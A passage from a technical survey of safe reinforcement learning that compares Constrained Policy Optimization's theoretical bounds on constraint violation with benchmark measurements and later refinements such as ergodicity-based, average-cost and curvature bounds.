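σ·R_n·√(xᵀΣx), with R_n² = [p + 2√(p·log(1/α)) + 2·log(1/α)]/n

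Here p is the number of parameters, n the number of samples, Σ the covariance of the gradient computed from one sample, and σ a constant that describes how heavy the noise's tails are. The penalty grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples.

The same argument applies to a cost gradient. For the humanoid, with 95 per cent confidence, R_n is about 0.43. If the sampled advantages have a typical size of 1 and σ is 1, the penalty at the edge of the trust region is about 12, which agrees with the estimate for pure noise. This is small compared with 5,629·ε_C unless ε_C is close to zero, but it is larger than the cost limit of 10. Sampling error could therefore explain violations as large as the limit, even without the shift in states.

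Their theorem assumes independent samples, but steps in the same run are not independent. It also holds only up to the errors of the linear and quadratic models, so it covers only some of the differences between CPO and Proposition 2.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, extend the violation bound itself. Their cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the run, so the cost return is the probability of failure. They train a *critic*, a network that predicts this probability, to err on the high side. Their ceiling is

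χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

where χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate, and Δ the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. Deliberate pessimism thus buys a safety margin.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that the error term ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples. This rate looks too optimistic, because the error of an average over N independent runs normally shrinks as 1/√N. They also conclude that the failure probability stays below a small number, but the bound's last term is small only if ε_C is. At CPO's settings, that term exceeds 1, the largest possible probability, once ε_C passes 0.0002. They still saw failures in their experiments with χ set to zero. They attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which they say the theory cannot account for precisely.

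Sampling error can be treated more completely when the problem has a finite number of states. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) bounds, with high probability, the estimation errors accumulated over a whole training run. But the bound's constant grows in proportion to the number of states, so the bound is useless for a robot with continuous joint angles.

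### Padding the cost

In most of its experiments, CPO constrains a padded cost, which provides a practical safety margin against all these errors. Achiam and colleagues call this technique *cost shaping* and write the padded cost as C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ is never negative. This Δ is unrelated to the critic's overestimate. In their experiments, it is the estimated probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 20 steps, or 5 steps for the point mass in Circle. A small neural network learns to predict this probability from the recorded runs, with further training at every update.

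Suppose the robot spends 10 per cent of its discounted time near the boundary, where the network predicts a 30 per cent chance of entering the zone, and Δ is zero elsewhere. The padding then adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 200 = 6 to the cost return. Under a limit of 10, the surrogate constraint allows a real cost of only 4. A robot that keeps well away from the boundary incurs almost no padding. The prediction also gives the algorithm a signal before any real cost occurs, which helps when costs are rare.

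In Ant-Gather, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the padding by 0.01, presumably because the full probability would have been too large for a limit of 0.2. They left Point-Gather unpadded because its runs are short.

The padding changes whenever training updates the network. The same policy can therefore be under the padded limit in one round and over it in the next, and CPO may then need a recovery step.

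To test the padding, Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without it and compared the real cost returns. Padding generally brought the real cost closer to satisfying the constraint, and they report that it almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without padding, CPO still nearly satisfied the constraint. So on these tasks the shift in states, the sampling noise and the simplified optimisation together caused only a small overshoot, although the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

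## What violations have been measured?

In benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026, CPO often finishes training above its cost limit, usually by about a tenth of the limit and in one task by a third. Proposition 2 allows far larger overshoots. Comparing the two requires care because the benchmarks count costs in different units from the theorem and average away the extreme updates that a worst-case bound covers.

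### Final costs on Safety Gymnasium

Most of the recent evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. *CSPO* trained CPO and several other algorithms on nine of them. In the five locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast. In the four navigation tasks, it has to reach a goal and incurs a cost for entering unsafe regions. An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, and the total cost limit is 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, the limit allows 25 unsafe steps per episode.

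The discount factor was 0.99 and the KL radius 0.01. Training lasted 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, or 500 updates at one per batch. Each algorithm had five independent runs that differed only in their random *seed*. The table shows CPO's cost per episode over the last 100 batches for seven of the tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Type | CPO's final cost | Excess as a share of the limit |
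|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | navigation | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 33% |
| Hopper | locomotion | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 12% |
| CarGoal | navigation | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 10% |
| PointGoal | navigation | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 8% |
| PointButton | navigation | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 0% |
| Ant | locomotion | 19.6 ± 1.1 | none |
| Humanoid | locomotion | 18.3 ± 2.9 | none |

CPO was clearly over the limit in CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal. The interval for Hopper includes 25, so that excess could be chance.

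The paper's own algorithm met the CarButton limit, finishing at 23.4, as did a penalty method called EPO, at 24.2, but both earned less reward than CPO. Lagrangian PPO, a primal-dual method, finished at 25.8. It was also closer to the limit than CPO in CarGoal, at 26.8, and under it in PointGoal and Hopper. In Hopper, though, it earned a reward of 607, against CPO's 1,639, and the limit there is on speed, which a policy that barely moves forward can easily meet.

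A year earlier, Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks as part of their tests of C-TRPO, also with five seeds and 10 million steps. They report the cost of the last policy instead of an average over the last 100 batches. The cost was 33.5 on CarButton, almost the same as in *CSPO*. It was 28.2 on PointGoal and 28.9 on PointPush, in which the robot has to push an object to a goal. Based on averages over all eight tasks, they placed CPO in the group they label "probably unsafe".

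Measurements of a single policy are noisy. In Ant, the last policy had a cost of 25.1, close to the limit of 25, but the confidence interval runs from 7.6 to 36.4. Some of the five runs may have ended well over the limit and others far below it.

Both papers summarise their runs with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. This is sensible for comparing algorithms with only five seeds, because one extreme run can't determine the ranking. But a worst-case guarantee must hold for extreme runs too. The figures describe CPO's typical violation and will generally understate its largest ones.

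### Overshoot during training

The final cost also leaves out the robot's behavior during training. Milosevic and colleagues therefore record the *cost regret*, which adds up the excess over the limit across all policies in a training run. A policy 10 over the limit adds 10 and a policy under the limit adds nothing, so safe policies do not offset unsafe ones.

The next table gives their results for CPO. The last two columns assume 500 updates and a limit of 25, as in the *CSPO* runs.

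| Task | Final cost | Cost regret | Average excess per policy | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 33.5 | 6,067 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Hopper | 25.7 | 3,568 | 7.1 | 29% |
| PointPush | 28.9 | 2,701 | 5.4 | 22% |
| PointGoal | 28.2 | 2,532 | 5.1 | 20% |
| RacecarCircle | 23.1 | 2,247 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Ant | 25.1 | 1,324 | 2.6 | 11% |
| HalfCheetah | 23.1 | 1,142 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Humanoid | 16.2 | 117 | 0.2 | 1% |

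The final cost can be a poor guide to the regret. In Hopper, the last policy was only 0.7 over the limit. At that excess, 500 policies would have accumulated a regret of 350, a tenth of the actual figure, so most of the violation happened earlier. In RacecarCircle and HalfCheetah, the last policy was within the limit, but the robot had exceeded it many times earlier in training. In CarButton, by contrast, a constant excess of 8.5 would account for 4,250 of the regret of 6,067, which suggests that CPO settled above the limit.

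Only part of this regret comes from updates that overshot. An untrained robot may start above the limit, and the excess cost of its first policies counts towards the total until CPO brings the cost down to the limit. Proposition 2 does not bound the starting policy's violation.

Measurement noise can also add to the total. Suppose a policy's true cost is exactly at the limit of 25, single episodes vary around this with a standard deviation of 25, and each batch contains 20 episodes. The batch average then has a standard error of 5.6. Half of the batches will appear to exceed the limit, and because batches under the limit add nothing to the regret, the average apparent excess across all batches is about 2.2. Over 500 batches this adds up to roughly 1,100, although the policy never broke the limit. The true standard deviation differs between tasks, but noise could account for much of the smaller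 totals in the table. The totals for CarButton and Hopper are too large for noise of this size to explain.

CPO compares better with Lagrangian PPO on regret than on final cost. In the four navigation tasks, Lagrangian PPO accumulated between 1.3 and 3.7 times as much regret as CPO. Checking a cost constraint at every update seems to reduce violations during training, even where the final policy ends up slightly over the limit. This is little evidence for or against Proposition 2, since an algorithm can behave well for reasons that its worst-case theorem does not cover.

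The avoidable share of CPO's overshoot varies by task. In Ant, C-TRPO earned almost the same reward as CPO, with a regret of 244 compared with CPO's 1,324. In HalfCheetah, C-TRPO's regret was nine tenths lower. Their regrets were nearly equal in PointGoal and PointPush, and C-TRPO's was slightly higher in CarButton, at 6,300.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested a small change to CPO. Ordinary CPO stops taking recovery steps as soon as the trust region contains a policy that meets the limit, so its cost tends to stay near the limit. In the modified version, once the cost exceeds the limit, recovery continues until the cost falls to 80 per cent of the limit. This made CPO safer, but C-TRPO had lower regret even without this rule.

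### A limit on the chance of a bad episode

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gave CPO a different kind of constraint: at most 2 per cent of episodes may fail, where an episode fails if its total cost exceeds a cap. CPO can handle this without changes to the algorithm if the cost is redefined as 1 for an episode that fails and 0 for any other. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, and the cost limit is 0.02.

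Each of the three tasks was run with 30 seeds. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forward on a limited battery, and its energy use may not exceed 150. In PointGoal, the cost from hazardous areas is capped at 100. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a small grid, and each icy tile it steps on adds 1 to the cost, which is capped at 5.5. The table gives averages over the second half of training. The last column is the share of seeds whose average failure rate was at most 2 per cent.

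| Task | Failure rate without constraints | CPO's failure rate | CPO's seeds within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69% | 3.0% | 0% |
| PointGoal | 51% | 6.0% | 0% |
| IcyLake | 31% | 4.1% | 7% |

CPO avoided most of the failures that an unconstrained algorithm produced, but its failure rate was still one and a half to three times the limit. Only two of its 90 runs met the constraint. It also earned more reward in EcoAnt and PointGoal than the other constrained algorithms, as expected from a method that exceeds the risk limit.

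The paper also reports how much the failure rate fluctuated within each run. In EcoAnt the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, so CPO's rate of 3.0 per cent was steadily over the limit, by about two and a half standard deviations. In PointGoal the rate was 6.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so individual policies could be far worse than the average or comfortably within the limit. CPO is usually described as "oscillating around the constraint", which fits PointGoal much better than EcoAnt.

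These experiments were a hard test of CPO because failures are rare and the batches were small. For EcoAnt, 20 simulated robots ran in parallel for 100 steps per update. If each robot contributes one episode and the true failure rate is 2 per cent, two batches in three contain no failures. The estimated rate then has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the limit. The paper proves that the estimate's relative error grows without bound as the permitted failure rate approaches zero. Its own algorithm avoids this problem by using the mean and variance of the total cost, to which every episode contributes. CPO might have come closer to the limit with larger batches, but the paper does not test this.

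The violation bound is infinite at this experiment's cost discount factor of 1, but using the number of steps in an episode instead gives a finite bound. For an episode of 100 steps and a KL radius of 0.01, it allows an overshoot of about 1,400·ε_C. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous if the update changes the chance of failure by more than 0.0007 in even one state (ε_C > 0.0007). The measured overshoots were between 0.01 and 0.04.

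### Older results

The 2017 experiments had more favourable results. Achiam and colleagues concluded that CPO enforced its constraints, and in the two point-mass tasks the cost followed the limit almost exactly. The setting was easier in several ways. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data, compared with 20,000 in *CSPO*, and most of the tasks had a padded cost.

The limits are hard to compare directly because they use different units. The humanoid in the Circle task had a limit of 10 on its discounted cost at γ = 0.995. If the costs are spread evenly over a 1,000-step run, this permits about 50 unsafe steps, twice Safety Gymnasium's limit of 25. An estimation error of the same size was therefore a smaller share of the limit in 2017.

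CPO did worse on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper, so the poor result can't be blamed on a rival group running the algorithm badly. *CSPO* cites their study as evidence that simpler methods without CPO's second-order calculations can perform as well or better. The newer results also favor a simpler method on final costs, with Lagrangian PPO finishing nearer to the limit or below it in CarButton, CarGoal and PointGoal.

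### From episode totals to discounted costs

Proposition 2 bounds the discounted cost return, but the Safety Gymnasium results are undiscounted totals per episode. If costs are spread evenly over the episode, the discounted cost is the average cost per step times the effective horizon. A total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps averages 0.025 per step, so the discounted cost is 2.5 at γ = 0.99 or 5 at γ = 0.995.

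Some papers mix these units. *CSPO* defines the cost return as a discounted sum and the limit as a limit on that sum, but then identifies violations by subtracting the same limit from the average episode cost. If 25 were a discounted limit at γ = 0.99, it would permit a cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode, and CPO's cost of 33 in CarButton would be well within the limit. Milosevic and colleagues define cost values with an extra factor of 1−γ, which turns them into averages per step. With costs of at most 1 per step, such an average cannot exceed 1, but their table lists values between 16 and 34 for CPO, so these must be totals.

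For an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, assuming that costs are spread evenly can understate the discounted cost by a factor of ten at most, because no step has a weight above 1 and the average weight is 0.1. For example, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of 2.5 if they are spread evenly, 22 if they all come at the start, and about 0.001 if they all come at the end. Costs in a running or driving task probably recur throughout the episode, which would keep the error much smaller.

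After this conversion, CPO's final cost in CarButton is 3.3 against a limit of 2.5, an overshoot of 0.83. The overshoot is 0.31 in Hopper, 0.24 in CarGoal and 0.19 in PointGoal. The trivial ceiling at this discount factor is 100.

The conversion makes the magnitudes comparable, but Proposition 2 still does not apply to these runs. It assumes that the algorithm limits the discounted cost and solves each update exactly, and neither was true here. The comparison that follows therefore sets the size of overshoots in practice against the size that the proposition would allow at the same γ and δ.

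### Measured overshoot beside the bound

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows an overshoot of 1,400·ε_C. None of these three papers reports ε_C, which is needed to turn this into a number, or the overshoot of each update. *CSPO* measures how long violations last and how often they occur, but its table of those results covers six other algorithms and omits CPO. The ratio of the bound to the actual overshoot is therefore known only as a range over plausible values of ε_C.

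The lower end of that range follows from theory. With the cap on the shift in visited states, the true overshoot is at most 200·ε_C at γ = 0.99, and the violation bound is seven times that. If the old policy was within the limit, the bound is at least 14 times the true overshoot, because the performance-difference identity implies that one update can raise the cost return by at most ε_C/(1−γ), which is 100·ε_C. At γ = 0.995, the setting of the 2017 experiments, the two factors are 14 and 28. No benchmark with these settings could have measured a violation near CPO's bound, as long as the update satisfied its two constraints.

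The next table applies this to CarButton, where CPO's overshoot was largest. It treats the discounted overshoot of 0.83 as if a single update starting at the limit had produced it.

| ε_C | Overshoot that the bound allows | Ratio to the measured 0.83 | Where the value of ε_C comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0083 | 12 | 14 | the smallest value with which one update could overshoot by 0.83 |
| 0.07 | 98 | 118 | the point at which the bound becomes vacuous |
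| 1 | 1,400 | 1,700 | one state where the update changes the future cost by one unsafe step |
| 7.1 | 9,900 | 12,000 | the most that a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state permits |

The first row is very unlikely because it requires the new policy to be worse by the same small amount in every state it visits, and to change by no more than that in any other state. When a car is at the edge of an unsafe region, one action can lead to several more unsafe steps than another. Values above 0.07, which would make the bound vacuous, are therefore plausible in all of these tasks, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. The last row is not an upper limit for CPO, because the algorithm controls only the average KL divergence.

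For the same ε_C, the ratio of the bound to the overshoot is larger in tasks with smaller overshoots. With ε_C = 1, the bound is about 7,400 times the overshoot in PointGoal.

CPO's regret on CarButton is 6,067, or about 607 in discounted units. This is the total overshoot of hundreds of policies over the whole of training. If ε_C is above 0.43, Proposition 2's bound on the overshoot from a single update is larger than that total.

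That total also only loosely limits how bad the worst update can have been. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible excess in an episode of 1,000 steps is 975. A regret of 6,067 could therefore come from six excesses of about that size in a run with almost no other violations, or from a steady excess of 12. The training curves in *CSPO* are limited evidence against the first pattern being common, because they average five seeds and a spike in one run appears at only a fifth of its height.

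Better data would take little extra work to collect, because CPO already estimates the cost advantages. At each update, an experimenter could estimate ε_C from the recorded states and store the next batch's cost beside it. Noise in the advantages would push the estimated maximum up, and rare states missing from the batch would hold it down. Even so, such a log would be close to a measurement and could replace the four rows of the table.

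A violation far below the bound can still matter to someone deciding whether a robot is safe enough. Proposition 2's bound is at least 14 times the CarButton overshoot of 0.83, but that overshoot is a third of the permitted cost. The limit allowed the car 25 unsafe steps per thousand, and after 10 million steps of training it was still taking 33.

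## Can the dependence on the discount factor be reduced?

A bound that holds for every problem and uses only ε_C and the average TV distance cannot drop a factor of 1/(1−γ), because the constraint violation in the two-state chain is too close to the bound in Corollary 2. A smaller bound needs more information about the problem, and the most useful is how quickly the effect of a wrong action fades. The proof of Corollary 2 assumes that the effect never fades, and Dai and Gluzman tighten that step.

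### Discounting as a restart

Suppose that after every step the robot continues with probability γ, and otherwise an operator resets it to a state drawn from the starting distribution. At γ = 0.995, a reset happens once every 200 steps on average. In the long run, the fraction of time the robot spends in state s is exactly d^π(s). A change in d^π is therefore a change in the long-run behaviour of a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Mathematicians already had results on how sensitive such chains are to changes in their transition probabilities.

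Applied to the restarting chain, these results lead to the same identity as step 2 of CPO's proof, in which the inverse matrix (I − γP_{π′})⁻¹ multiplies the displaced probability, (P_{π′} − P_π)·d^π. The improvement comes in the next step. The entries of the displaced probability add up to zero, because probability that leaves one state arrives in another. CPO's proof doesn't use this fact. Dai and Gluzman bound how much the inverse matrix can enlarge a list whose entries add up to zero, and call the answer the *ergodicity coefficient*:

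τ₁ = the largest value of ‖(I − γP_{π′})⁻¹·x‖₁, over all x with ‖x‖₁ = 1 and entries that add up to 0

When two copies of the robot start in different states and both follow the new policy, their expected discounted visits to each state can differ. The effect of the starting state is half the sum of the absolute differences over all states. τ₁ is the largest such effect for any pair of starting states. Each copy's expected discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so τ₁ is at most 200 at γ = 0.995.

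Dai and Gluzman state their theorem for rewards and multiply every return by 1−γ. In those units their penalty is 2γετ₁ times the average TV distance. Anyone who sets this beside Corollary 2 will think that both horizon factors have gone, but the change of units removed one of them. In CPO's units, for costs, the theorem gives

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C·τ₁/(1−γ)

The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) adds up costs over the effective horizon. Removing it would require a different way of measuring cost.

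### From 5,629 to 28 in the best case

Suppose that under the new policy the next state doesn't depend on the current one. The two copies of the robot then become interchangeable after a single step, and τ₁ is 1. At γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the coefficient of ε_C falls from 5,629 to

√(2 × 0.01) × 0.995 / 0.005 ≈ 28

With costs of at most 1 per step and a limit of 10, the new bound becomes vacuous only when ε_C reaches 6.8, compared with 0.034 for the old bound.

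Even this bound can be loose. A robot that sorts unrelated parcels cannot influence which parcel comes next, so its policy does not affect the states it visits, and the surrogate is exact. The bound still allows an error of 28·ε_C because its proof replaces changes in transitions with changes in actions, as CPO's proof does.

The next table gives τ₁ for several kinds of behaviour at γ = 0.995.

| Behaviour of the new policy | τ₁ | Coefficient of ε_C | ε_C at which the bound becomes vacuous |
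|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the zone with probability 0.3, always leaves at the next step | 0.77 | 22 | 8.8 |
| Next state independent of the current one | 1 | 28 | 6.8 |
| Two-state chain with no way back, η = 0.1 | 9.6 | 269 | 0.71 |
| Identical laps of 100 steps | 25 | 702 | 0.27 |
| Two-state chain with no way back, η = 0.001 | 167 | 4,694 | 0.040 |
| Two regions that the robot can never leave | 200 | 5,629 | 0.034 |

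For the robot in the first row, CPO's bound with the actual divergence was 763. Replacing one factor of 200 with 0.77 lowers it to 49.8, and the true cost return is 46.0.

The two-state chain with no way back has τ₁ = 1/(1−γ+γη). With half the range of the averaged advantages in place of ε_C, the TV version of the bound becomes

γη²/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γη)]

which is the true cost return for every η. The overlap argument of Lobel and Parr is also exact here, but Dai and Gluzman need only the average TV distance.

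The laps show that τ₁ doesn't quite measure memory. Two copies of the robot that start on opposite sides of a perfectly regular circuit stay on opposite sides forever. But each visits every point once per lap, so their visits differ only in timing, and over many laps the differences largely cancel. τ₁ is about a quarter of the lap length. A robot whose position is predictable far into the future can therefore still have a small τ₁, as long as it keeps returning to the same places.

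Capping the shift in visited states already limited the overshoot to 400·ε_C without knowledge of the transitions. At CPO's KL radius, the new bound is tighter than this one only if τ₁ is below about 14. For laps of 100 steps, the cap still gives the better bound.

### A second saving, inside ε_C

Quickly fading effects also keep ε_C small, because an action can raise future costs only while its consequences last. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the expected future costs of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 1 + γτ₁, where τ₁ now belongs to the *old* policy. The 1 is the immediate cost, and the rest is the largest effect that a different next state can have. If the KL divergence is at most δ in every state, then

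ε_C ≤ √(δ/2)·(1 + γτ₁)

With τ₁ at its maximum of 1/(1−γ), the bracket equals 1/(1−γ), which gives the earlier estimate of 14.1. With τ₁ = 1, the estimate is 0.14. If both policies have τ₁ = 1, the overshoot is at most 28 × 0.14, or about 4, compared with a bound of 79,600 when nothing is known about the transitions.

Two of the three horizon factors in the every-state estimate therefore come from allowing consequences to last forever. A guarantee of 14 would be useful to a designer with a cost limit of 10. However, tasks with τ₁ near 1 are more like sorting parcels than walking, and CPO's trust region limits only the average divergence, not the divergence at every state.

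### Nobody knows τ₁ before the update

The coefficient depends on the transition probabilities under the new policy, and the algorithm has no data from that policy. Knowing that the old policy recovers quickly from mistakes doesn't help much, because the new policy may be the first to enter a region it cannot leave, as in the two-state chain with a one-in-a-million leak.

An algebraic rearrangement of the identity moves the difficulty elsewhere. The two policies can swap roles:

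d^{π′} − d^π = γ·(I − γP_π)⁻¹·(P_{π′} − P_π)·d^{π′}

In this version, the inverse matrix belongs to the old policy, whose transitions the recorded runs sample. But the TV distance must be averaged over the states the *new* policy visits, and that distribution is also unknown. An algorithm that limited the divergence in every state could still use this version, because the maximum over all states bounds any average, but it would need one constraint per state.

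Dai and Gluzman give two upper bounds on τ₁ that are easier to interpret, if not to compute. Their first bound uses the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which describe how fast differences between starting points die out. If λ₂ is the second largest eigenvalue in absolute value and the problem has n states, τ₁ is at most (n−1)/(1−γ|λ₂|). When |λ₂| is well below 1, the denominator stays away from zero as γ approaches 1. The numerator, however, can make the bound loose. When the next state is independent of the current one, λ₂ is zero and the bound is n−1, although the true τ₁ is 1. For a robot with continuous joint angles, the bound is infinite because there are infinitely many states.

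The other bound doesn't count states. Suppose that from any state, after ℓ steps, the robot is back in the starting distribution with probability at least p. Then

τ₁ ≤ 2ℓ/(1 − γ + γ^ℓ·p)

If a robot has a 50% chance of such a natural restart every 10 steps, τ₁ is at most 42. At γ = 0.995, even if the restart is certain, the formula improves on the automatic limit of 200 only when ℓ is 70 or less. The restart condition also has to hold from every state under the new policy, so an engineer would need a physical reason to believe it, such as the machine resetting itself after every part.

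### Constraints on the long-run average

Some tasks have no natural discount factor. A factory robot that runs for years should keep its *average* cost per step under a limit, and a policy that is safe for the next 200 steps may not stay under that limit. As γ approaches 1, the theorem of Dai and Gluzman becomes a bound on the difference between two long-run averages, if every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. The penalty is then 2ε·τ₁ times the average TV distance, with τ₁ at γ = 1, so it no longer contains a discount factor.

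In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) had already proved bounds for this setting and used them to build a version of TRPO for average rewards. Their bound contains the average divergence and either the mixing time of the chain or *Kemeny's constant*. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps the robot takes to reach a randomly chosen target state, where the probability of choosing each state is the long-run fraction of time the robot spends there. It is the same from every starting state.

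Kemeny's constant grows with the number of states. If each next state is an independent draw from 1,000 equally likely ones, reaching a particular state takes 1,000 steps on average, so Kemeny's constant is about 1,000, while τ₁ is 1. Dai and Gluzman show that τ₁ is the smallest constant that can be used here, so their average-reward bound is at least as tight as Zhang and Ross's in every problem, and much tighter in problems with many states.

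Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, carried the approach over to constraints. Their algorithm solves CPO's update with long-run averages in place of discounted returns. For a feasible old policy, their ceiling on the new average cost is

limit + √(2δ)·σ·ε_C, where σ is the largest value of 1/√(1−λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the new policy's chain other than 1

and ε_C is defined with average-cost advantages. They describe σ as tighter and easier to compute than Kemeny's constant.

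The square root makes σ too small. When differences between starting points shrink by a factor λ per step, their total effect is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1−λ), with no square root. Suppose an agent moves from state s0 to s1 with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.01. An update raises the first probability to 0.002. The share of time spent in s1 rises from 9.1 to 16.7 per cent, so the TV distance between the old and new state distributions is 0.076. The average TV distance between the policies is 0.0009. If no policy can make the agent move less often than the old one did, the constant in the paper's lemma is 9.5, which gives an upper bound of only 0.009 on the distance between the state distributions.

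The same chain is a counterexample to the cost bound. If the old policy never incurs a cost, and the new one also takes an action with a cost of 1 in s1 with probability 0.001, the surrogate's error is about four times the bound given by Agnihotri and colleagues. Their proof takes the square-root inequality from a textbook. Replacing σ with τ₁ repairs the argument but loses the claimed simplicity.

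Their theorem also covers an infeasible old policy, by adding the square of that policy's largest violation to δ under the square root. This addition seems unnecessary, because the theorem assumes that the new policy solves the update, and any solution has an average KL divergence of at most δ, whatever the old policy's cost was.

None of this affects the algorithm, because the update doesn't contain σ. In experiments with a KL radius of 0.0001 and γ = 0.999 for CPO, ACPO earned 41 per cent more reward than CPO in Ant-Gather while meeting the constraint, but it had more violations in two traffic-control tasks. The results support using average-cost advantages for average-cost constraints, but they don't test the bound.

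In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) explains that the average case is harder because discounting implicitly controls how far the state distribution can shift, and averaging does not. In the restarting chain, the operator erases the effect of every past mistake by returning the robot to the start, and CPO's proof relies on nothing else to erase it. Without discounting there is no operator, so recovery has to come from the task itself.

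### The factor that disappeared from CUP's bound

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *CUP*, claimed an improvement that needs no such property of the task. CUP first improves the policy for reward and then moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost constraint. Its bound is built around GAE, the advantage estimator with the setting λ that CPO also uses. For λ = 0 the published penalty was

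2γε_C/(1−γ) times the average TV distance

in place of CPO's 2γε_C/(1−γ)². Yang and colleagues described this as tighter by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.995, and concluded that CUP's violation bound is tighter than those of CPO and two later algorithms.

The two-state chain with no way back is a counterexample to this proposition. It satisfies every premise, but at γ = 0.995 and η = 0.01, the surrogate is zero and the true cost return is 1.33, which exceeds the claimed upper bound of 0.04.

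With λ = 0, the bound on the shift in states contains one factor of 1/(1−γ), and the general theorem multiplies the result by another, but the proposition that combines them is missing one of the two. When λ > 0, the penalty also includes a division by |1 − 2γλ·|S||A||, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Adding a million states that the agent can never reach would then bring the penalty close to zero without changing the task.

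Yang and colleagues dropped the claim in a later version with a new title. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, say that for λ = 0 their bound matches CPO's, and they now present it as a generalisation of CPO's result. In the same notation as before, the new penalty is CPO's multiplied by

(1−λ)·(1 + γλ·(|S|−1))

This factor is 1 at λ = 0. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.995, it exceeds 1 once the problem has 22 states, and it is 47 with 1,000 states. The generalisation is therefore much looser than the original in any problem of realistic size.

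In very small problems the factor falls below 1, and the bound fails again. In the two-state chain with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.9, the later bound allows a cost return of 0.015, but the true cost return is 0.033. The old policy never incurs a cost, so the surrogate is zero for every λ. GAE uses several future steps, and the formula evaluates those steps on states that the old policy would reach. The error term omits the new policy's drift during those steps.

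The violation theorem in the later version has a separate problem. CUP adds a penalty with weight β to the cost surrogate, and the theorem's extra term is proportional to β. Yang and colleagues infer that the violation vanishes as β goes to zero. But setting β = 0 leaves CPO's plain surrogate constraint, which does not rule out violations. The extra term ought to shrink as β grows, because a larger penalty gives more protection.

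CUP's results in the simulated running tasks are the same in both versions. In Ant, CUP finished with a cost of 99 against a limit of 103, while CPO finished at 121. In Swimmer, CPO had only 5,000 steps of data per update and reached a cost of 42 against a limit of 24.5, a larger relative excess than in any of the Safety Gymnasium tasks. The experimenter chooses CUP's weights, so its good results don't depend on the theorem and didn't change when the theorem lost the factor.

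### Curvature in place of the horizon

A bound can also avoid the discount factor by measuring the cost directly as a function of the policy's parameters. Juntao Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) do this for undiscounted runs of a fixed length in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*. They point out that most safety benchmarks limit an undiscounted total over a finite run, while CPO and its relatives predict a discounted sum over an infinite one. In their tests, the error in such predictions could exceed the change in cost being predicted.

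Their algorithm, CGPO, uses a *differentiable simulator*, a program that can compute how the outcome of a run changes with every parameter of the policy. This gives the gradient of the total cost itself, including the effect of the policy on later states. CGPO predicts the new cost with a straight line along this gradient and keeps the squared length of the parameter step below a limit δ̂. Taylor's theorem then gives

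J_C(θ_{k+1}) ≤ d + ½·ε·δ̂

Here J_C is the undiscounted cost of one run, d is the cost limit, and ε is the largest second derivative of the cost anywhere along the step. (This ε is unrelated to the maximum cost advantage.)

The formula contains no horizon, but the second derivative depends on the horizon. For comparison, if the two-state chain has η as its only parameter and costs are discounted again, the second derivative of the cost return at η = 0 is 2γ/(1−γ)², or 79,600 at γ = 0.995. The ceiling on the cost return for a step to η = 0.001 is then 0.040, exactly what Corollary 2 gives with half the range. The true cost return is 0.033. For an undiscounted run of T steps, the second derivative for the same chain is T(T−1), or 999,000 for 1,000 steps.

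So the curvature bound doesn't avoid the worst case, but its ε depends on the task. When mistakes have short-lived effects, the cost has low curvature and the bound is small. CPO's formula uses the same coefficient whether the effects are short-lived or long-lived. Arguments based on the KL divergence of whole sequences weaken the dependence on the horizon in another way.

A simulator that can be differentiated twice gives the second derivative at the old policy, in one chosen direction, with a few times the computation needed for the gradient. For ε, however, the theorem requires the largest value over every policy between the old parameters and the new ones. Checking a few of these policies would give an estimate but no guarantee, and it would mean running policies not yet shown to be safe, which is acceptable only in simulation. For tasks without a differentiable simulator, CGPO can learn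 a model of the environment, but the derivatives are then those of the model rather than the environment.

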